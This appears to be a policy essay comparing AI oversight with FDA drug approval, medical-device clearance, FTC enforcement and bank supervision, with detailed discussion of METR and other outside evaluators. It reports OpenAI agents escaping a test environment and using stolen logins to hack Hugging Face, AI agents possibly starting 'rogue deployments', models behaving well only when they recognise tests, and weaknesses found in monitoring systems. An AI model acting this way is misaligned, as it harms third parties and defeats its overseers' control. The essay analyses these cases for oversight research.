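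Stanford HAI reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31. It also warns that the 2025 edition changed the indicators. That edition also added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because of these changes, the fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates how much a typical company changed. The gap between IBM and xAI is more informative because it shows how much openness depends on each company's choice.

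### Punishing a false claim afterwards

The company Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general content. In 200 essays, 98% accuracy would mean four mistakes, while 53% would mean 94, close to the roughly 100 expected from tossing a coin.

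Federal Register (2025), the official notice of the case, records that Workado promised this accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the company had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing. The tool may well have been more accurate on academic writing than on other text.

The FTC issued its complaint against Workado in April 2025 and made its order final on 28 August. The order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without "competent and reliable evidence". The law behind it is stronger than the one that let sellers of patent medicines go free, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. But the FTC still has to find the product on the market and show that the claim is false or unsupported. It also generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this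 kind, so a company that exaggerates risks little more than being ordered to stop.

Enforcement was narrowing as 2026 began. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing assistant that customers could use to produce fake reviews, after the Trump administration told it to review earlier cases that might burden AI. But the FTC had accused Rytr of helping others deceive, not of exaggerating how well its product worked, so the reversal doesn't mean the agency has given up on cases like Workado's.

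These few FTC cases show that a company could advertise 98% when a fairly simple test would have given a very different number. Because the FTC picks cases it expects to win, we can't tell from them how often AI companies exaggerate.

### Medical AI and the light gate

By 4 September 2026, the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology (Baser, 2026, *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*). Nearly all were authorised through the substantial-equivalence route, which often requires no clinical trial.

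*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examines the FDA's public summaries for all 903 devices listed by August 2024. A little over half (505) reported a clinical study of the device's performance, 218 stated that no such study had been done, and 180 didn't mention the subject. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised trials. About half of the summaries that reported a study didn't give its design, and only 36% gave the device's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it detects.

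Very few studies measured whether patients did better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked 34 of the devices to registered trials, but only three had been tested on outcomes such as death or serious illness. This is probably an undercount, because they found the registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, and companies may leave those links out. Outcome trials matter more for some devices than others. Stored scans that specialists have already measured are a good test of software that only measures the size of a tumour, but accuracy on old scans isn't enough for software that sets the order in which patients are treated.

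Two studies examined whether devices without clinical evidence later had more problems. One of them, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, after adjusting for company type, medical field and year of clearance. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route.

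A follow-up study weakens this evidence that skipping the test does harm. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied much the same list of devices and found a similar raw difference: companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But companies had also recalled 12.1% of devices that included a machine and only 2.1% of those that were pure software, so some of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this difference, which Lee and colleagues had not done. They estimated that a typical radiology device had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it didn't, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely.

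Recalls are also an unreliable measure of quality. A company that watches its products closely will find more faults to fix, and software that misses tumours may never be recalled if nobody notices the errors. The link between missing evidence and recalls is plausible, but these two studies don't show that it is large.

Doctors and hospitals notice the lack of evidence too. Angus (2025), reporting on a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*, contrasts drugs with health AI, which has little agreed structure for evaluation. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, said the biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy.

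### Software that needs no clearance

Some medical software doesn't face even the lighter review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises a doctor generally isn't a medical device if the doctor can review the reasons for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption, making it easier to sell software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. It also relaxed its guidance on wellness products, so some wearables that estimate things like blood pressure don't need review if the company doesn't claim they diagnose or treat a disease.

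There was a reasonable case for this. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that developers had been removing useful features, such as urgent alerts and exact probabilities, to avoid FDA regulation. This gave doctors worse tools without making patients any safer. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) adds that some companies dropped promising products because of the cost of authorisation, while others avoided medical claims or called their products wellness tools. Supplement makers also word their claims carefully to avoid needing authorisation.

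The exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can see the software's reasons can judge its advice. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good reason not to rely on that assumption. Many American hospitals used it, without FDA clearance, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Doctors can check an alert and decide it's wrong, but they get no alert for a patient the model misses, so they could use it for years without learning how many it had missed.

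Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop for their own use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. The idea has some appeal, because a hospital has the patient records it needs to check its own model and isn't trying to sell it. But its staff would be judging their own work, and a model that does well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients or scanners.

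Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies medical AI, argued in written testimony to a congressional committee that the FDA should replace long, opaque reviews with tests of how well a system predicts on representative data it has never seen (Obermeyer 2025). This would deal with several of the problems that ruined SWE-bench Verified, provided that the data stayed secret. It would work best where someone can look up the right answer later, such as whether a patient had sepsis. A contributor to a Penn LDI discussion would go further and create a federal office, funded by developers' fees, to certify AI that acts without a doctor.

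Generative AI, the kind that writes free text, is harder to test than software that labels a scan, because it can give a different answer each time. The FDA published a discussion paper on it in August 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much an error would matter, an approach the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing doctors and hospitals told the FDA that developers should be responsible for these tools' safety and performance, and are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers do have the best access to their tools, and often the most skill at evaluating them, but they are not independent.

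RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) argues that the agency relies too much on review before sale, since doctors are reassessed throughout their careers. More monitoring after sale makes sense for software that changes often, but the cancer drugs with overdue confirmatory trials show the risk of relaxing the first review before the later checks are working.

### Snake oil and solved problems

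In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the title phrase for AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. They mainly criticize software that predicts what will happen to individual people, such as which job applicant will do well or which defendant will commit another crime. They doubt that any amount of data would make such predictions accurate. In one scientific contest they discuss, 160 teams had thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 families and tried to predict outcomes such as children's school grades. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula using four facts.

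In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that debates about whether AI is fair or ethical usually take for granted that it works. They collected cases where it didn't work. Some systems attempted something impossible, like reading criminal tendencies from a face. Others had ordinary engineering faults or failed outside the laboratory, and some never had the abilities their sellers claimed.

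This criticism fits Workado and the sepsis model well, but not frontier models' record in mathematics and programming. In 2026 AI systems proved several results that mathematicians had been trying to settle for decades, and many of the proofs are in a form that a computer can check. A proof checker is a small program that goes through a proof line by line and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or what they hoped to sell. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they care about, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

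Machine-checked proofs also avoid the best-of-many problem. If a company runs 10,000 attempts at a proof and publishes the one that succeeds, the theorem is just as true as if the first attempt had succeeded. Selection misleads people only when a bad answer can pass by luck, and a false theorem has essentially no chance of passing a sound proof checker. However, the proof doesn't show how often the system fails or how much the attempts cost.

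A single product launch can include both checkable results and testimonials. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and says that the testimonials from early customers still read as AI-written. Physicists can check the solutions, but the testimonials are about as useful as those for the patent medicine Hamlin's Wizard Oil, even though the model is a far better product.

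### What can buyers check for themselves?

Some of the best evidence about AI comes from mathematics, which has no regulator, while hundreds of medical devices passed through a federal agency without a clinical study. The comparison isn't a fair test of oversight, because a theorem is much easier to check than a diagnosis. But it suggests considering what kind of claim is being made before deciding whether a regulator should review it.

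| Claim | Can a buyer check it? |
|---|---|
| The model proved this theorem | Yes, with a proof checker |
| The model can write a program that does this job | Mostly, by running the program, though hidden faults may take longer to appear |
| The tool detects AI-written text 98% of the time | Yes, by trying it on texts of known origin, but not by using it on new ones |
| The software helps patients live longer | No, this needs a controlled trial |
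| The model almost never does something dangerous | No, this needs far more tests than one buyer can run |

Programming tools are largely experience goods, which buyers can judge by using them. A company can try two for a week, keep the better one and switch a month later. Bad tools should lose customers fairly quickly, and an agency approving each one would probably add more delay than information. Security flaws are an exception, because a program can work normally for months before someone breaks into it.

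A teacher who runs a student's essay through Workado's detector can't tell whether the verdict is right, so in daily use the detector is a credence good. But the same teacher could run 50 essays that students wrote by hand in class and count how many it wrongly flags as AI-written. Buyers mostly need someone to do this test once and publish the results, as a consumer magazine would. A hospital could test a sepsis warning in a similar way, by comparing old alerts with what happened to the patients. But many hospitals don't have the staff for it, and each would be repeating work that one good study could do for all of them.

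Claims that something rarely happens are the hardest to support. If a buyer sends a model 300 requests and sees no dangerous answer, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 3 ÷ n. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 requests, someone would need about 300,000 tests that resemble real use, all without a failure. A model that handles ten million requests a day could meet that standard and still fail nearly 100 times a day. Only the developer sees anything like that many real conversations, and the transparency index found that the use of models after release is one of the subjects companies are most secretive about.

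## Can outside evaluators of AI do what drug reviewers do?

To count a model's rare failures, an outside evaluator would need the developer's records of real use, but usually gets only what the developer chooses to share. An FDA reviewer who finds data missing can refuse to approve the drug until the company supplies the data. Congress could give AI evaluators a similar power, but other differences between drugs and AI models would remain.

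Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. They thought AI met these conditions poorly in 2024, but stressed that this could change as the industry developed.

| Condition | Drugs | AI in 2024 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A molecule, which the law defines | No agreed definition of a risky model, and many people can modify one | Still no fixed product, so some evaluators assess the whole company |
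| Identifiable firms | A named company submits each application | A few well-known developers, but many businesses building on their models | Much the same, though the leading developers now deal regularly with evaluators |
| Tests that measure known risks | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Many risks with no reliable probability | Better tests of dangerous skills, but no settled way to measure the risk of losing control |
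| Visible testing | The FDA sees trial plans and results | Patchy, inconsistent records | Long system cards and some outside reviews, mostly at the developer's discretion |
| Visible development | Hard to sell an unlisted drug at scale | Large training runs that computing suppliers could detect | Evaluators see some unreleased models, mostly by invitation |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and courts | In their early stages | Still young |

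Regulation itself helps create some of these conditions. Drug companies have departments that deal with the FDA, and the records these departments produce make the companies easier to watch. OpenAI and Anthropic had already set up similar teams when Carpenter and Ezell were writing.

The institutions around AI are further behind. A patient usually needs a prescription, and an insurer pays only for drugs on its list, so doctors and insurers do much of the FDA's enforcement. No one needs a prescription to use a chatbot, and in 2025 some American insurers asked state regulators to let them sell policies that exclude claims about AI, which would remove one source of pressure on the companies that use it.

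### A product that keeps changing

A pill sold today contains the same molecule that volunteers took in the trial, and the manufacturer needs the FDA's approval before making a major change to how it produces the drug. Because all the patients took the same thing, reviewers can combine the evidence from thousands of them.

Unlike a drug's molecule, an AI model can change a good deal after its evaluators have finished. The developer updates it. Customers may fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples, which can weaken its safeguards. They may also connect it to a web browser and a company's email. Epoch AI raised models' scores on a coding benchmark partly by giving them better tools, so a test without those tools would have understated what the same models could do.

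A regulator that had to approve every change to a product would soon have a long queue, but if it ignored changes, its approval would no longer apply to the product being sold. As a compromise, the FDA lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. They can then make those changes without a new application. This works for changes the maker can foresee, but not for changes or uses that customers come up with.

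*Certified Safe* (2024) uses aircraft certification as its model instead of drug approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a company designing a new type of plane agree on requirements for that design, and the company then plans tests for each one. The same approach would let a regulator write different requirements for a chatbot and for a model that runs a company's computers. But the Boeing 737 MAX went through this process, and 346 people died in two crashes. Boeing had made a piece of flight-control software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

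Another approach is to evaluate the developer rather than the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined how four companies used and monitored AI agents internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than before each release. Bank supervisors work similarly, because a bank's loans change daily.

None of these methods works well once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone can then modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Even a model that a company never releases carries some risk. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug mostly sits on a shelf, but someone could steal a model's weights and run it.

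### Harm that starts before the sale

Patients bear most of a drug's risks and receive most of its benefits, and they can refuse to take it. Some drugs also endanger other people, such as antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect others. With AI, harm to other people could be the main worry. For example, people attacked by a hacker using AI usually haven't agreed to take any risk.

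In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had got out of the environment where the company was testing them. The agents needed information for a task, so they used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A rule about what OpenAI may sell would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents were still in testing.

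Evaluators used to see a model mainly in its final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every agent. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it gains if people accept this argument, but the incident does support the argument.

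Drug law offers a partial model, because the FDA can also block a drug before its first human trial. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar check for AI developers, who would need permission to begin a very large training run and would have to predict what the model would be able to do. The FDA can rely on animal studies when it makes this decision. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably the record of smaller or earlier models, but that record is an unreliable guide if new abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

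### Risks nobody can put a number on

Many drugs strain the liver, so reviewers know to check it. If a few trial patients have both raised liver enzymes and jaundice, with no other explanation, reviewers take this as a serious warning, because experience suggests that at least one in ten such patients will die or need a transplant. Reviewers can therefore make a rough estimate of deaths from blood tests before anyone in the trial has died.

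AI evaluators have no such table. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks, which have a known probability, from uncertainties, to which nobody can assign one. Carpenter and Ezell think some AI harms may be uncertain in this sense, and others may be ones nobody has thought of yet. They compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, so passing them was little evidence that a firm could survive the collapse that followed.

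Two years later, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a similar verdict in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, since companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, but that evaluators can produce more evidence now.

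In its report on the four companies, METR examined whether internal AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. This is a careful judgment by people who had seen a lot of evidence, but it isn't a measured rate like the ones in a drug trial.

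A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Similarly, patients in a drug trial may report feeling better if they know they are getting the real drug, so researchers don't tell them which treatment they are getting. Hiding a test from an AI model is harder, because test situations often look artificial. Companies publish results on tests of good behavior, but Cotra notes that training may only have taught the models to do well on such tests.

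This makes rare failures even harder to rule out. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 10% provide any information, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes three million tests instead of 300,000. In practice, evaluators don't know what share the model recognises, so they can't make this correction with confidence. More realistic tests help, and so does studying what goes on inside the model, but the most direct check is to look at what it does in real work, and evaluators need the developer's records to do that.

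### Screening for danger alone

The FDA approves cancer drugs that kill some of the people who take them, because the cancer would kill more. Most proposals for AI would instead have a regulator judge only whether a model crosses a line, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and leave buyers to judge how useful it is.

It is partly sensible for a regulator to check AI systems only for severe dangers and not for usefulness. Buyers can judge a programming assistant by using it, and no agency could list everything a general-purpose model is good for. Such a regulator can also ignore the great majority of AI products.

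A model's dangerous and useful abilities overlap. Much of the knowledge a model would need to make a virus more harmful would also help someone developing a vaccine. If a regulator considers only dangers, every improvement in the model's knowledge of biology counts against it. Drug regulators handle a similar problem by approving a drug for particular patients and uses. Anthropic did something comparable when it released one version of a model to the public and kept another, with looser safeguards, for vetted users.

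A test that considers only danger also gives no guidance when refusing approval would be dangerous. A model that finds flaws in widely used software could help criminals, but it could also help people fix those flaws first. Carpenter and Ezell warn that testers can imagine a catastrophe for almost any powerful model, so a regulator that blocked models on that basis alone would block almost all of them. The regulator would have to consider how likely the catastrophe is and what people would do to prevent it.

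### Who pays the evaluators, and what can they see?

A drug reviewer's verdict is more credible than the seller's claim because the reviewer has access, skill and independence. Outside evaluators of AI have each of these to some degree.

Donations fund METR. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though the companies give it free use of their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The British institute also helps fund METR, so if the two agree about a model, that should count for somewhat less than two unconnected opinions.

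Commercial evaluators are a newer group. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

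There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in funding. Still, it suggests that a large consulting firm's reputation isn't enough of a safeguard when the firm has a client to please.

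Outside evaluators can now see more than they used to. In METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company provided access to its most capable internal model and to the unedited reasoning the model writes before it answers. Each also shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. This is still far less than FDA reviewers see of a drug company's evidence, but few people outside these AI companies had ever seen as much.

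The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could remove confidential information, and any of them could leave the exercise without METR saying so. So readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew because it disliked what METR was finding. Readers of medical journals had the same problem with antidepressant trials that were never published there.

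METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted the removal of information. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a customer trying to choose the safer company would have wanted those comparisons. A drug reviewer has no reason to withhold findings to keep companies applying.

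The government centres also rely on companies' goodwill to see unreleased models, and they don't publish everything. When the British institute began testing, it said it would release only some of its results, partly for national security reasons. CAISI can test models with public weights without permission, and in 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The findings may well be right, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business, so whether it will criticise an American developer is a better test of its independence.

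Evaluators' skill is easier to demonstrate. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where someone from Redwood Research, another research group, had helped. Both companies have capable security staff, so the outside evaluators found weaknesses that skilled insiders had missed.

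Too few people have this skill. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff besides its leaders, and CAISI was about as small in May, while the FDA office that reviews new drugs has more than 1,000 people. A message quoted in *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced", and says they struggle to build tests quickly enough and to read all the developers' safety claims. Small organisations that hold several companies' secrets are also attractive targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

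### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it wants evaluators to see the private evidence and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

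The METR team at Anthropic has six members. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of the team's conclusions. However, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, and it provides their equipment and workspace.

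METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, shows how these terms work in practice. METR staff had spent more than eleven weeks on it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that they held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

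METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It based the estimate partly on an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration.

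Readers can argue with the part about benchmarks in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but not with most of the rest. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that this information could help other developers accelerate their own AI research, which is a fair reason to withhold it. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it listed the kinds of evidence affected.

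The outcome is still far from what Cotra had asked for six weeks earlier. She wanted evaluators to publish enough evidence for outside scientists to reach their own conclusions, partly so that people could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. The FDA also keeps trade secrets confidential, but it publishes its reviewers' analyses of the trials behind approved drugs. Researchers used those reviews to show how much journal articles had exaggerated the benefits of antidepressants.

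METR did use its access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May. METR (2026) published both the original version of that review and one updated for changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on how the two differed, which a captured evaluator would have little reason to do.

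In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the outside evaluator METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that under the standards that apply to accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

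The complaint about social ties is reasonable but hard to act on today, because most people who know how to evaluate a frontier model have worked with or near the people who build them. The complaint about authority is stronger. Anthropic could legally end the arrangement, though doing so would embarrass the company. Its chief executive seems to accept that goodwill isn't enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among the things he wants legislation to cover.

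### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The two sides disagree about why the three researchers were dismissed. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments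 to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers also wrote that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle this, because the messages and the investigation are private. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient was trustworthy. OpenAI also didn't cut METR off entirely. METR's report on weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system came out two weeks after the announcement, although METR may have finished the work earlier.

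But the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will probably tell an evaluator less. Written rules about what staff may share would help, as would a way for evaluators to request information without making one employee responsible for the answer. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. By contrast, the law entitles FDA inspectors to see many of a drug company's records without its managers' approval.

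### Living with the bank

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he cited bank supervision as a precedent. In the United States, examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies spend years working closely with the largest banks. Carpenter and Ezell say government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but that figure comes from an occupational category that also includes people who work for financial companies.

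Close supervision of banks appears to do some good. Beverly Hirtle and colleagues (2020) found that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district received more attention from supervisors than similar banks in other districts. These banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, and they didn't grow more slowly.

Closeness may also make supervisors more lenient. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks under the same rules. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, partly because state regulators paid more attention to the local economy, and perhaps because they had fewer resources. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. An evaluator can therefore become lenient without being corrupt, by seeing things from the host's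 side.

Banking has also had a disputed dismissal. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Segarra said her own managers at the New York Fed had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her because of her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds.

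Access and skill are also of little use if nobody acts on the findings. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the usual number for similar banks. They had identified several of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time.

Bank examiners have powers that METR lacks. A bank can't send them away, and their agencies can order it to change what it is doing. But their reports are secret, and even the bank generally may not publish them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on what it tells the public. METR therefore loses more when evidence is removed than a bank examiner would.

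Embedding evaluators in a company does seem to make them less independent, but the loss is probably smaller than the gain in access, at least while they publish their disagreements. Evaluators could reduce the loss by rotating their staff between companies, as some bank regulators do, and by having a second team that has never worked at the company check the conclusions. The developer can also end the relationship, while the evaluator can't force it to continue. That imbalance existed before embedding and would be harder for evaluators to fix.

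### Drug testing was young once too

Drug regulators didn't wait for mature tests, though people often argue against an FDA for AI on the grounds that AI tests are immature. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, ten years before the publication of the British trial of the antibiotic streptomycin that helped make randomised trials a standard way of testing medicines. Several types of heart drug still had no well-designed trial when experts reviewed them after the 1962 law.

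Carpenter and Ezell say the FDA's standards developed together with the science of testing. For example, work on cancer drugs, especially at the National Cancer Institute, shaped the agency's use of phased trials. Companies then had a reason to get better at running trials, because they couldn't sell a drug without them. A requirement to test frontier models could give developers the same reason to improve their testing methods.

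Early drug researchers had crude methods, but they could find out which ones worked by seeing whether patients recovered or died. AI evaluators cannot check predictions about catastrophes that way, but they can check smaller predictions. For example, they could forecast how often a company's agents will break their instructions over the next three months, then compare the forecast with the records. An evaluator who was usually right would deserve more trust on the larger questions, though predicting large failures from small ones would still require judgment.

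Outside evaluators also have few companies to watch, which pessimists tend to overlook. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best in industries with a small number of large firms. *Certified Safe* puts the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million in 2024, and the trend at the time pointed to $1 billion by 2027. Training runs of this size need so much computing power that suppliers can notice them. METR could cover a large part of frontier AI development in the United States by dealing with four companies.

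Cheaper training methods and developers who publish their weights could weaken this advantage. Concentration also gives each developer more power over a voluntary evaluator. The FDA deals with hundreds of drug companies, and none of them can sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. If one of METR's four participants had withdrawn, METR would have lost a quarter of its subjects, and under the terms of the exercise it could not have told anyone.

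## What have governments built for AI so far, and who wants something stricter?

METR can study an AI company only with the company's permission, and the US government has little more formal power over a new model. Yet in June 2026, two of the world's most capable models went offline for 18 days after the Commerce Department sent their developer a letter. Over the year, the Trump administration considered FDA-style approval, signed an order that ruled it out, and then began doing something similar without a law authorizing it.

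### From approval to a voluntary review

President Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris weeks later that the future would be won "by building". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes how Anthropic's Mythos changed the administration's attitude to regulation. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match Mythos at hacking, and officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release. Some wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block its release.

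A draft order in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026). Trump called off the signing, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar", still advised the president. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks then secured a 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. He also pushed for a clause against licensing, with help from Kevin Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch.

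Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Its section on frontier models states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

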